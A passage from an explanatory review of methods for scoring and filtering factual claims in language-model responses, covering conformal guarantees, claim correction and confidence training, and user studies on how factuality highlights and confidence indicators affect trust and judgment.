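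The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of labelled responses, so a developer who labels one small set and keeps using its threshold may get a smaller share of error-free responses than the guaranteed level. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 responses in half, chose a threshold on one half and tested it on the other. The share of error-free responses had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across splits, partly because each test used only 25 responses.

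What counts as "false" also depends on the labels. Mohri and Hashimoto accepted subjective claims and rejected unverifiable ones, so their guarantee covers more than factual errors. An empty response counts as correct because it contains no false claims.

Other conformal methods guarantee different things, so a "90% guarantee" can have very different meanings. *IntroConformal* (2026), which checks descriptions of images, limits the expected share of unsupported claims among the claims left after filtering. It would meet a 10% limit even if every filtered description had ten claims and one was unsupported. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) instead aims to return a set of answers in which at least one is correct.

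### Different subjects, different error rates

Gaps like the one between famous and obscure people in the example also occur in practice. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) used one threshold for eight categories of prompt, with a target of 80% error-free responses. The actual rate ranged from 73% for landmarks to 86% for inventions with Mistral 7B, and from 65% for artworks to 88% for films with Gemma 3 12B.

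The simplest solution is to choose a separate threshold for each category, but this requires several hundred labelled responses per category and a way to identify the category of each new prompt. Rubashevskii and colleagues instead trained a small network to estimate from the prompt how strict the filter needs to be. The table shows how far the rate in each category was from 80%, averaged over the eight categories.

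| Method | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 3.6 points | 6.5 points |
| Threshold adjusted to the prompt | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |
| Separate threshold for each category | 0.3 points | 0.5 points |

The adjusted method almost removes the differences between categories in this test, but its formal guarantee still holds only on average over all prompts. If the network is inaccurate on a new subject, the error rate for that subject can be much higher than the target.

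Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, provide guarantees for particular groups, such as medical topics, if the developer defines the groups in advance. In their test on biographies, a single threshold gave different error rates depending on how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. Their method kept the rate close to the target at every level of popularity by removing more claims about rarely viewed subjects. Without strong assumptions about the data, no method can provide a guarantee for every possible prompt and still return useful output.

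### How much of the response is left

Requiring every remaining claim to be true is demanding for long responses. If errors were independent, each claim in a 25-claim response would need a 99.6% chance of being true for the whole response to have a 90% chance of being free of errors. In a four-claim response, each claim would need a 97.4% chance.

Detectors are rarely accurate enough to find so many safe claims. At the 80% target, the filters that Rubashevskii and colleagues tested removed 81% to 82% of the correct claims and left an average of four or five claims per response. Adjusting the threshold to the prompt changed which responses lost the most claims but had little effect on the total removed. These filters scored claims by claim-conditioned probability, the method based on competing words, which is often less accurate than comparing repeated answers. Mohri and Hashimoto kept about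 half of the claims in GPT-4's biographies at the same target, but the two studies used different models and labels, so their scores can't be compared directly.

Better scores let the filter keep more claims. Cherian and colleagues trained a combination of four existing scores to keep as many claims as possible. On medical questions, with a 90% target, this raised the share of claims kept from 24% to 39%.

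An adaptive version of the method lowers the target probability for difficult prompts. When asked how often people need a shingles vaccine, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote four sentences about age, doses and timing. Guaranteeing a 90% probability of no false claims required removing nearly all of the answer. The adaptive method kept almost all of it and reported a 63% probability instead. Across the medical questions, the goal was to keep at least 70% of the claims, and the reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%. These probabilities were well calibrated in testing, but GPT-3.5 Turbo supplied the labels by comparing its own claims with reference answers, which were often written by a language model too.

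Retrieved documents do not remove the trade-off. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models reference texts containing the information they needed, then filtered the responses. At high factuality targets, many filtered responses were empty or too vague to answer the question. They therefore also measured how often a response kept at least one claim and whether a reader could still work out the answer. Using a larger model to score the claims did not reliably help. A small entailment classifier did at least as well as the language models on biographies, with about a thirtieth of the computation gpt-oss-20b needs for the same amount of text.

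The same study tested what happens when the labelled responses differ from those in use. When the labelled responses came from GPT-4 and the test responses from Qwen3 4B, the share of error-free results could fall below the target, especially on mathematics problems. Replacing some true claims in the test responses with plausible false ones also lowered this share sharply. Adding enough false claims to the labelled responses restored the target rate, but made the threshold so strict that many more responses were left empty. A developer who changes the model, the prompt or the way the system extracts claims may therefore need new labels.

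Filtering can also break an argument, because the basic method treats claims separately. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 got one step of a calculation wrong, and the filter removed that step, leaving a partial solution for the user to finish. In a longer argument, later steps might depend on the missing one. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes an extension called coherent factuality, which links each claim to the ones it depends on and requires the remaining claims to make sense together. This extension needs an accurate record of which claims depend on which, and that may not be available.

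### Removing, generalising or correcting a claim

Removal is only one way to treat a claim with a low score.

| Action | Possible result for the false Curie claim | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | No mention of the physics prize | A score | Losing true claims |
| Make it vaguer | "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics" | A score for each vaguer version | Losing the detail the user wanted |
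| Correct it | "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903" | Reliable evidence | Changing claims that were already true |

Bouchard and colleagues dropped the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, without a conformal guarantee, and the share of true claims rose from 0.72 to about 0.90. For every 100 original claims, the filter kept about 45 true claims and 5 false ones. It removed about 23 of the 28 false claims but also 27 of the 72 true ones, so more than half of the claims it removed were true.

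The result is also much weaker than a 90% chance that the whole response is free of errors. If a filtered biography has 12 claims and each independently has a 90% chance of being true, all 12 will be true only 28% of the time.

Replacing a claim with a vaguer one can keep some of its information, and Mohri and Hashimoto's theory allows for this. For example, Abraham Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky. If a model names the wrong town, a system could replace the town with "Kentucky", which is true. If the original claim entails the vaguer one, the vaguer one is at least as likely to be true. In their experiments, however, Mohri and Hashimoto only removed claims.

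Liu and Wang include such a choice in an example they wrote to teach a model the format they wanted. The claim that police killed two demonstrators in Chicago on 3 May 1886 gets a confidence of 0.4, because sources disagree about the number. The claim that police killed several demonstrators gets 0.95, and only this claim appears in the final answer. It could still be wrong if only two died, since "several" usually means more than two.

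Correcting a response can preserve both its topic and its detail. FactCorrector (Carnerero-Cano et al.) gives a language model the response, the claims FactCorrector judged false, and the evidence about those claims. The model rewrites the false claims and removes any claims that FactCorrector could not verify. The process repeats until the share of supported claims reaches a target or stops improving.

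On a set of explanatory answers, about half of which contained errors planted by a language model, FactCorrector raised factual precision from 0.78 to 0.97 with Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.62 to 0.84 with gpt-oss-120b. These figures are probably too favourable, because the checker that guided the corrections also graded them. Precision reached 0.95 when Llama corrected the answers using only what it had learned in training, so retrieved evidence was not always the main reason for the gain. FactCorrector made little difference on answers to history questions, where precision was already about 0.89 or higher.

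A human evaluation of 30 answers was less favorable. The system fully corrected 67.4% of the false claims but preserved only 60.9% of the true ones. Answers averaged 2.3 false and 4.4 true claims, so the system fixed about 1.6 errors and failed to preserve at least 1.2 true claims per answer. In another test, on 100 true claims, a judge model found that FactCorrector kept the meaning of 87% with Mixtral but only 60% with Llama. A corrected response therefore needs checking again, ideally with a different verifier.

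Correction also takes a lot of computation. FactCorrector compares every claim with every retrieved passage, so 10 claims and 30 passages require 300 model calls. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues trained a smaller model to correct a response in one call, but it improved precision less than FactCorrector did with all four models they tested.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Liu and Wang's CURE (Claim-level Uncertainty-aware Reasoning) trains the model itself to attach a confidence score to each claim. The model first reasons about the question, then lists its claims with their scores. Finally, it writes an answer using the claims that scored at least 0.8 and includes the scores in the text.

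Training has three stages:

1. **Format.** The model learns from about 3,000 examples. VeriScore checks the claims against search results, and a larger model adjusts the confidence scores to be high for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. Reinforcement learning then rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with the model's reasoning.
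2. **Calibration.** The larger model revises the confidence scores in one of the model's outputs but leaves the claims unchanged. Training teaches the model to prefer the revised version. Since only the confidence differs, the model cannot improve simply by writing easier claims.
3. **Accuracy.** Reinforcement learning adds 0.4 to the reward for each true claim and subtracts 0.6 for each false one. Including a claim therefore pays off on average only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. The reward does not apply to the words and numbers that express confidence, so this stage should not undo the previous one.

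Liu and Wang also tried rewarding accuracy and calibration together. As the claims became more accurate, the model learned to give nearly all of them high confidence, with about 95% of its scores above 0.9. Rewarding accuracy and calibration in separate stages raised AUROC on FactBench from 0.62 to 0.67.

CURE improved AUROC on FactBench from 0.54 to 0.67 and reduced ECE from 0.162 to 0.136, compared with the original Llama 3.1 8B, whose confidence the researchers estimated from token probabilities. On biographies, the share of supported claims rose from 46% to 66%, but ECE worsened from 0.124 to 0.189. Liu and Wang attribute the original model's better calibration on biographies to uniformly low confidence in mostly wrong claims. Uniformly low confidence could explain the lower ECE, but it would not produce the original model's AUROC, which was slightly higher than CURE's (0.69 compared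 with 0.68).

CURE is therefore better supported as a way to make responses more accurate than as a source of reliable probabilities. Its 0.8 cutoff also provides no guarantee, because CURE does not set it with a conformal method. Mohri and Hashimoto's procedure works with any score, so a developer could apply it to CURE's confidence scores, but would first have to label responses from the trained model.

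## What do people do when a response shows factuality scores?

Even an accurate score may not help the reader. Researchers measure its effect in four main ways: which display people prefer, how much they trust the system, how easy they find it to check the response, and how accurately they judge what is true. A display can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. Suppose one correctly colours red the false claim that Curie won the physics prize in 1911. A reader might like the colours and find the response easy to check, but still believe the claim, or start to doubt the true claim that she was born in Warsaw.

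The first three measures need only a rating or a ranking. Measuring judgment requires responses with known errors and a task in which people accept or reject what they read. The task also has to include correct answers, because a display that made people reject everything would end overreliance (accepting a model's output when it is wrong) but make the model useless.

### Which displays do people like and trust?

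Do and colleagues measured preference, trust and perceived ease of checking, but not the accuracy of people's judgments. They ran two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. Participants saw a question, a response and a source text, which the researchers told them to treat as correct. In the first experiment, the question was which films Beyoncé had starred in and with whom, and about half of the response was wrong. Participants rated the plain response first. They then rated three styles of factuality indicator:

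- **Colour everything:** every part of the response has a background colour, from red for a score of 0 to green for 1.
- **Colour the doubtful parts:** only parts that score below 0.5 have a colour.
- **Show numbers:** every part has a coloured underline and its score.

Each style appeared once with scores for phrases and once with scores for single words or names. In the phrase versions, one wrong word lowered the score of the whole phrase. The second experiment used new participants and a question about either medicine or human resources, and about a third of the scored words were wrong.

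The table shows average ratings out of 7. A dagger (†) marks a statistically significant difference from the plain response, in either direction.

| Display | Trust, first experiment | Trust, second experiment | Ease of checking, first | Ease of checking, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain response | 2.63 | 2.75 | 4.29 | 4.81 |
| Phrases, colour everything | 3.31† | 3.67† | 4.74† | 5.03 |
| Phrases, colour the doubtful parts | 3.22† | 3.38† | 4.53 | 4.58 |
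| Phrases, show numbers | 3.21† | 3.55† | 4.38 | 4.51 |
| Words, colour everything | 3.62† | 3.34† | 4.72† | 4.23† |
| Words, colour the doubtful parts | 3.49† | 3.18† | 4.88† | 4.44 |
| Words, show numbers | 3.54† | 2.94 | 4.32 | 3.57† |

Colouring every phrase was the most popular design. In the first experiment, its lead over the other two phrase designs could have been due to chance. In the second, participants ranked all seven versions together, and it beat the other six, with an average rank of 2.56 compared with 5.14 for the plain response. It also raised trust in both experiments, but made checking significantly easier only in the first.

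Scoring single words gave less consistent results. Colouring every word made checking easier in the first experiment and harder in the second. Do and colleagues suggest that responses in the second experiment had too many marks, since they contained 17 or 39 scored words, compared with 10 in the first. If so, word-level colouring is likely to work worst on long responses, where readers have the most claims to check.

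### Should trust rise when half the answer is wrong?

Trust went up with the coloured version, even though its text was the same as the plain version's and still half wrong. Whether this was a mistake depends on what people were rating, which was how much they trusted the AI system, given the information on the screen. A system that marks its errors deserves more trust than one that doesn't, even if its answers are equally bad. A single rating cannot separate trust in the answer from trust in the scores. Average trust stayed below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so participants still did not trust the system very much.

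Do and colleagues argue that the scores helped people adjust their trust in the right direction. They grouped participants by their ratings of the plain response's accuracy. In the first experiment, trust rose among the 87 people who had given it a low or middling rating and fell among the 17 who had rated it fairly accurate. The second experiment showed the same pattern, with groups of 91 and 13.

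This is weak evidence because people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more average one the next time, whatever they see in between. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed a group that rated the plain response twice. They also made the scores to match the known errors. A real detector would colour some false claims green, and higher trust in the system could then make readers more likely to believe them.

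### Hiding doubtful claims instead of marking them

Another option is not to show the doubtful claims at all. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, compared this with highlighting and measured both trust and judgment. They divided 148 employees of their company into five groups. Each person read four biographies of little-known people, written by ChatGPT, in which people had labelled an average of 43% of the claims as false. One group saw the biographies unchanged. The others saw one of four versions, which would treat the false Curie claim as follows:

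- **False claims highlighted:** "won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911" appears in orange.
- **True claims highlighted:** everything except that claim appears in blue.
- **False claims removed:** "[..]" replaces the claim.
- **False claims made vague:** the text says only that she won the Nobel Prize in Physics.

After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct. They could open the person's Wikipedia page to check.

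| Version | Trust in the system (out of 5) | Correct judgments | Opened the Wikipedia page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| False claims highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| True claims highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| False claims removed | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| False claims made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

People trusted the versions that removed false claims or made them vague significantly more than any of the other three. This higher trust is easier to justify than in the IBM experiments, because the text had become more accurate. People also made significantly better judgments with these two versions than with the one that highlighted false claims, but not significantly better than with the unchanged text.

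The highlights were based on human labels, so someone who rejected every highlighted claim and accepted the rest would have been right every time. Surprisingly, people who saw the highlights were right only 66% of the time. This was lower than without highlights, although the difference was not significant. They may have taken a highlight to mean that a claim was uncertain rather than false. They also opened the Wikipedia page less often than the other groups, but this difference could also be due to chance.

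Highlighting doubtful parts raised trust in the IBM experiments but not in this one. The studies' designs may explain the difference. Do and colleagues showed everyone the plain response and then the marked versions, so participants could see what the scores added. Do and Geyer showed each person only one version, as an ordinary product would.

The test also favoured removing claims. Every claim left in the text was true, so a reader only had to check whether the statement appeared there. Few participants knew anything about the people in the biographies, so they were unlikely to notice what was missing. With a real detector, many of the missing claims would be true, as they were when Bouchard and colleagues filtered biographies by score. Do and Geyer accept that hiding text could deprive readers of valuable information, and suggest letting them reveal it by moving the mouse over the gap.

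### Do highlights help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) found in *HoT* that highlights can make wrong answers more convincing. HoT, or Highlighted Chain of Thought, prompts a model to mark the key facts in a question and to mark them again where they reappear in its answer. The highlights show where a fact came from and are not factuality scores. A model can copy the right numbers from a question and still miscalculate.

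The researchers asked 63 students to judge whether answers to mathematics and reading questions were correct. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Each student judged ten answers, either all with highlights or all without, and had up to two minutes for each. Highlights cut the average time per answer from 62 seconds to 47. Students with highlights accepted 84% of the right answers, compared with 79% for those without, but they also accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28%. These figures are imprecise because there were few students and their results varied widely.

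Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are more often right than wrong in normal use, and estimate that highlights would still improve people's judgments overall. On the figures above, this is true if more than about 75% of the answers are right. If 90 of 100 answers were right, students would judge about 82 correctly with highlights and 78 without. They would also accept 4.5 of the 10 wrong answers instead of 2.8, which may matter more than the overall improvement if an error has serious consequences.

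Highlighting uncertain words can have the opposite effect. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. People answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice on the LSAT questions was wrong half the time. One group saw words coloured pink if the model had given them a probability between about 37% and 61%, and red if the probability was lower. Another group saw ordinary advice with a short reminder to verify it.

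On the LSAT questions, highlighting reduced the share of people who switched to wrong advice from 56% to 38%. The share who switched to right advice also fell, from 66% to 52%, but this drop was not statistically significant. If both drops are accurate, highlighting would improve decisions only when less than about 56% of the advice is right, and few people would use a model with such low accuracy. In the estimation task, highlighting did not significantly reduce reliance on bad advice, but it reduced the rate at which people adopted good estimates almost in full from 47% to 30%.

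The reminder worked better than highlighting on the LSAT questions. It was the only change that significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice, but it had no such effect on the estimates. Bo and colleagues think people may also learn to ignore a warning that never changes.

Highlighting had other drawbacks. People who saw it rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and took longer to use it. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more when they made the wrong choice about the advice than when they made the right one.

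In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) also coloured words by their probability, but found that people agreed with the model more. They asked 192 people to answer eight difficult medical questions with the help of GPT-4o mini's responses, four of which were right and four wrong. The first group saw no uncertainty information. The second saw uncertain words in darker shades of red. The third saw a diagram that split the response into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty. The fourth saw a bar with one uncertainty value for the whole response.

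The table shows the results of all three experiments. The last column is the gap between the first two, calculated before rounding. A larger gap means people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The figures for Bo and colleagues are from the LSAT questions and include only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice, so the gaps can be compared only within each study.

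| Study and display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, plain | 79% | 28% | 51 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, facts from the question highlighted | 84% | 45% | 39 |
| Bo and colleagues, plain | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Bo and colleagues, uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Bo and colleagues, reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 |
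| Villavicencio and colleagues, plain | 83% | 52% | 31 |
| Villavicencio and colleagues, uncertain words coloured | 89% | 57% | 31 |
| Villavicencio and colleagues, diagram of arguments | 82% | 52% | 30 |
| Villavicencio and colleagues, one value for the response | 77% | 55% | 22 |

In all three experiments, highlighting words or phrases mostly made people more or less willing to accept both right and wrong answers. In the medical experiment, colouring uncertain words raised acceptance of each by about six points, so the gap between them did not change. The overall share of correct answers was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

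It is unclear why similar colouring made people more cautious in one experiment and more accepting in the other. Bo and colleagues had people commit to an answer before they saw the advice, so they had their own answer to return to, but most people could not have answered the medical questions without help. Sparse colouring may also have reassured people. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used scores like those current models provide, which are often overconfident, so a wrong answer could contain little red.

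The colours in these experiments showed token probabilities, which also reflect doubt about wording, rather than the claim-level scores discussed in earlier sections. Bo and colleagues also avoided questions of fact because they wanted problems that people could solve by reasoning. A display based on a good claim-level detector might therefore do better, but these results do not show that it would.

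### When a display takes the place of checking

A score should direct readers to the claims that most need checking. In the medical experiment, people who saw the diagram of arguments checked outside sources less often than people who saw no uncertainty information. Before answering, they clicked on links in the response for 32% of questions, compared with 56%, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They did not agree with the model more often, and they were less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these people used the diagram to judge reliability instead of consulting outside sources.

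The diagram differed from the other displays in more than its level of detail, so the detail may not be what mattered. It added arguments for and against the answer, and its uncertainty values came from asking the model, while the word colours came from token probabilities.

Colouring words did not significantly change how often people checked. Some participants called the colours an "attention guide" and others called them "visual noise". One said that a lot of red made them want to double-check, which suggests that a passage with no red would seem safe. *SpanUQ* (2026), which introduces a detector for uncertain phrases, warns that readers may assume unhighlighted text has been checked, but it does not base this on an experiment with users. The warning applies most to errors that a model repeats every time, because consistency scores miss them.

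The design that IBM employees preferred colours every phrase. A false claim with a high score therefore gets a green background, which could reassure readers even more than no mark would.

Links to sources may help people more than explanations from the model. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on the model's answers whether they were right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced it on wrong ones. Unlike an explanation, a source gives the reader evidence that does not depend on the model. People still have to read the source, though, and in Do and Geyer's experiment about four in ten did not open the link even when the biography had no marks.

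### What does "85% confident" mean to a reader?

The largest study so far, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), tested indicators for whole responses. The researchers interviewed eight people, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151. All were regular AI users in the United States.

The interviewees, who were between 16 and 29 years old, all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was. But they disagreed about what a confidence score of, say, 85% would mean:

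- The response has an 85% chance of being correct.
- 85% of the response is accurate.
- 85% of the response comes from the source it cites.
- The system has already checked its answer.

Some interviewees switched between these meanings during the conversation. The differences matter because someone who thinks the system has already checked the answer has little reason to check it again. Calibration tests the first meaning, and the third is closer to faithfulness, so a perfectly calibrated detector can still mislead a reader who has a different meaning in mind.

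Wording can also change how people respond to expressions of doubt. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal version did.

In the survey, 79% of people said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice, compared with 42% for games and entertainment. About 95% said they verified responses at least sometimes, usually by searching online or looking at the sources. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common methods.

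In the experiment, each person saw a screenshot of one question and one answer. The question was how to care for a snake plant, how fast a block accelerates, or how much of the blood pressure drug labetalol to take. The answer was either right or wrong. For example, the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Some people saw no indicator. Others saw one of five:

- a label saying that confidence was high or low
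- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence

The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right. Participants rated how accurate the answer seemed and how much they trusted the chatbot. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

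People were poor at recognising errors. Across the whole experiment, they rated the accuracy of wrong answers 3.63 out of 5 on average, and of right answers 3.78. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, high confidence raised the average rating from 3.62 to 3.77. This effect was small, but about as large as the effect of the answer being right.

The choice of indicator made little difference. Before people learned the truth, trust was slightly higher with confidence labels or source icons than with percentages, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages. Ratings often did not differ between people who saw an indicator and people who saw none.

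These differences disappeared after people learned whether the answer was right. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points if it was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. An indicator only estimates whether an answer is right, so it adds nothing once someone knows. In ordinary use, readers don't find out straight away, so the ratings given before people learned the truth are a better guide to how an indicator affects a reader.

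Finding out that an answer was wrong does affect how people judge a system over time. Trust fell further, on average, when the wrong answer had come with high confidence than with low confidence. One interviewee expected to be "very mad" about a confident mistake and to probably stop using AI. Warren and colleagues conclude that indicators that understate confidence may be safer than ones that overstate it.

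The experiment cannot show whether phrase-level scores would also have small effects. An indicator for the whole response does not show where an error is. The wrong answer about the snake plant recommended daily watering, direct sunlight and a temperature of 18–24°C. Only the first two instructions were wrong, but a low-confidence label casts doubt on all three. A good phrase-level display would mark only the two wrong ones. One interviewee asked for the parts that needed checking to be in bold. Participants in the experiment also made no decision based on the answer and could not open its sources, so they had little reason to pay close attention to any indicator.

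The confusion about what confidence means is more likely to remain. If a display gives the false Curie claim a score of 0.60, the reader no longer has to wonder whether 60% of the whole response is accurate, but could still take the score to mean that the claim has a 60% chance of being true, that it partly matches a source, or that the system has checked it and found it mostly right. A colour without a number is even more ambiguous.

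## What separates working detectors from usable interfaces?

Readers can't understand a score of 0.60 beside a claim unless they know how the system calculated it. In several of the main experiments on factuality displays, the researchers chose the scores themselves or took them from people who had already checked the text, instead of using a detector.

### Where the scores in the experiments came from

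Do and colleagues wrote the response about Beyoncé's films themselves and scored each part by hand against the source. For their second experiment, they took a correct response from a language model and edited errors into it. Software then scored each word or phrase by how close its meaning was to the matching part of the correct version. A real detector could not work this way, because a system that already had the correct answer could show it instead.

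Do and Geyer used human labels from an existing collection of biographies. A language model wrote the vague versions of the false claims, and the researchers corrected its output so that its mistakes would not affect the results. Warren and colleagues set the displayed confidence to high or low regardless of whether the answer was right.

AUROC gives a rough way to compare these scores with those of real detectors:

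| Experiment | Source of the scores | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Do and colleagues, first | The researchers' comparison with the source | About 1 |
| Do and colleagues, second | Similarity to a known correct response | About 1 |
| Do and Geyer | Human labels | 1 |
| Warren and colleagues | Fixed levels, unrelated to correctness | 0.5 |

Real detectors fall between these extremes. The best consistency scores and entity probes reach an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 on long responses. Except in the studies by Bo and colleagues and Villavicencio and colleagues, which used real token probabilities, the display experiments therefore show how people respond to scores that are always right or carry no information, but not to scores that are usually right.

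Do and colleagues fixed the scores because they were comparing designs, not scoring methods, and wanted to control the range of scores that people saw. If readers do badly with a real detector, it can be hard to tell whether the display or the scores are at fault. Detector papers usually evaluate the scores instead, reporting AUROC or F1 without testing any readers. *HILL* (Leiser, Eckhardt and colleagues, 2024) described the same split between technical work that left out users' views and design recommendations that nobody had built into a working system.

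### Systems that combine a detector and a display

HILL and *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan et al., 2023) were early attempts to join detectors with usable interfaces, with *RELIC* built around repeated answers. *FACTS & EVIDENCE* (Boonsanong, Balachandran et al., 2025) added web search. *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2026) checked only quotations, and *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu et al., 2026) ranked doubtful passages for the reader to check.

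| System | How it scores text | What the reader sees | People in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HILL | GPT-3.5 looks for errors in its own answer | Highlighted errors, links and one confidence score | 17 in a survey, 5 in interviews |
| RELIC | An entailment classifier compares each claim with other answers | Support for each claim, with passages from the other answers | 10 |
| FACTS & EVIDENCE | A language model compares claims with web pages | Sentences in red, orange or green, with the evidence | None reported |
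| Quotation underlines | Software matches each quotation to its source | A red, yellow or green underline that links to the source | 26 |
| U-Lens | A small model combines text length and token probabilities | A ranked list of doubtful passages, with explanations | 18 |

People trusted HILL more than its accuracy justified. In a test on 128 questions, it reported errors in 52 answers, but only 24 of those answers were wrong, and it missed another 14 wrong answers. Its confidence score averaged 84 out of 100 for right answers and 82 for wrong ones. Yet survey participants rated the validity of HILL at 6.0 out of 7 and ChatGPT at 4.8, even though HILL's answers came from ChatGPT. They were also less critical of HILL's factual statements. Leiser and colleagues warn that this could increase overreliance when HILL misses an error. They did not measure whether people accepted fewer wrong answers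 with HILL.

RELIC compares repeated answers for the user, a task that people find hard to do unaided. When Cheng and colleagues first watched five people do it by hand, one said that three answers were the most they could manage. Participants also differed in which claims they rejected. One rejected claims that appeared only occasionally, even if no other answer contradicted them, while another accepted claims missing from other answers unless another answer contradicted them. Detector designers face the same choice when they decide whether to score entailment or the absence of contradiction, so a single consistency score will not suit every reader.

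RELIC shows readers the passages that support or contradict a claim, so they can apply their own rule. They can also edit the response and see how the support changes. In the later study, ten people often used both features while checking text from InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the system helps people verify text, but the group was small.

### Does a real detector help people check?

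U-Lens provides the most direct test. Mei and colleagues asked 18 people to prepare two long responses by the open model Qwen3-8B for a teammate. Participants could check only five items per response, for example by opening a Wikipedia page. They used U-Lens for one response, while for the other the same detector labeled each sentence as having low, medium or high support.

| Measure | Sentence labels | U-Lens | Significant difference? |
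|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes | Yes |
| Checks spent on text without errors, out of 5 | 1.75 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Correct judgments after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% | No |
| Quality of the note to the teammate, out of 5 | 2.75 | 3.59 | Yes |

U-Lens helped people find errors worth checking and saved time, but it did not clearly improve their judgments. The study had only 18 participants, so it could easily have missed a real improvement.

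The fall in wasted checks is surprisingly large for a detector whose AUROC on new responses was 0.73 over all marked text and 0.65 on sentences. This could be partly because a detector can be more accurate at the top of its ranking than overall, and because people also used their own knowledge. But U-Lens could mark whole passages as well as words and sentences, and longer text is more likely to contain an error. In the test data, 47% of passages had one, compared with 25% of sentences and 14% of the shortest units. The benefit may therefore come partly from the choice of text to mark rather than from the ranking or explanations. Qwen3-8B also makes many mistakes, so with a more accurate model, more of the top-ranked items would be correct.

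The ranking also changed how people read. Six participants worried that it broke up their reading or made them overlook unmarked text. One said they would never check a sentence that U-Lens had left unmarked, while another spent extra time looking for errors it had missed.

Xu and colleagues asked 26 creative professionals to develop story ideas about climate change with an assistant that quoted from 162 documents. Participants' trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 out of 7 with coloured underlines, but they did not find checking significantly easier. The study measured what people looked at but not whether they judged the text correctly.

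With underlines, participants moved the mouse over citations 21 times on average, compared with 3.5 times without them. This comparison is misleading because about 95% of those 21 movements were over the underlines, which the other version did not have. Movements over the ordinary citation numbers fell to about one per person. Participants opened sources somewhat more often with underlines, but this could be due to chance. The clearest sign that the colours directed attention is that participants returned more often to red and yellow underlines than to green ones.

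### When does a score become a colour?

A coloured display needs thresholds, and these have no fixed meaning unless the scores are calibrated. FACTS & EVIDENCE colours a sentence green when at least 60% of the evidence supports its claims. The quotation system uses green from 0.8, on a score that measures how closely a quotation matches a document. Neither score is a probability that the text is true.

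Suppose, for example, that FACTS & EVIDENCE finds three passages for each of the four claims in the Curie sentence. The nine passages about Warsaw, 1867 and Paris support their claims, but the three about the prize contain no support for theirs. The score is 9/12, or 0.75, so the sentence turns green despite the error. A reader would have to open the list of claims to find the error.

The reported accuracy may not apply to these colours. Boonsanong and colleagues report an F1 of 0.84 on sentences from ChatGPT and 0.87 on sentences from Llama 2, but they give two conflicting rules for calling a sentence false. A sentence is false under the first rule if any passage fails to support it, and under the second if its score is below 0.3. Only the first rule would catch the error about Curie.

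HILL's confidence score is even harder to interpret. Half of it comes from the model's rating of its own accuracy and 30% from the number of errors it reports. Working links contribute 10%, and political neutrality and the absence of paid content contribute 5% each. Suppose an answer about Curie has two working links, a self-rating of 90, one reported error and full marks for neutrality and lack of paid content. Its confidence score would be

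0.1(0.6) + 0.5(0.9) + 0.3(0.75) + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.835

The reader would see a confidence of about 84% for an answer in which HILL had reported an error. The links raise the score as long as they open, even if the pages don't support the answer.

### A reliable check of a narrower question

The quotation system flagged 84 of 1,340 quotations, and 79 of the 84 were faulty. The assistant had invented 37, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased 6. This success rate is much higher than HILL's because checking whether words appear in a document is far easier than checking whether a claim is true. Xu and colleagues did not review the other 1,256 quotations, so the number of missed errors is unknown.

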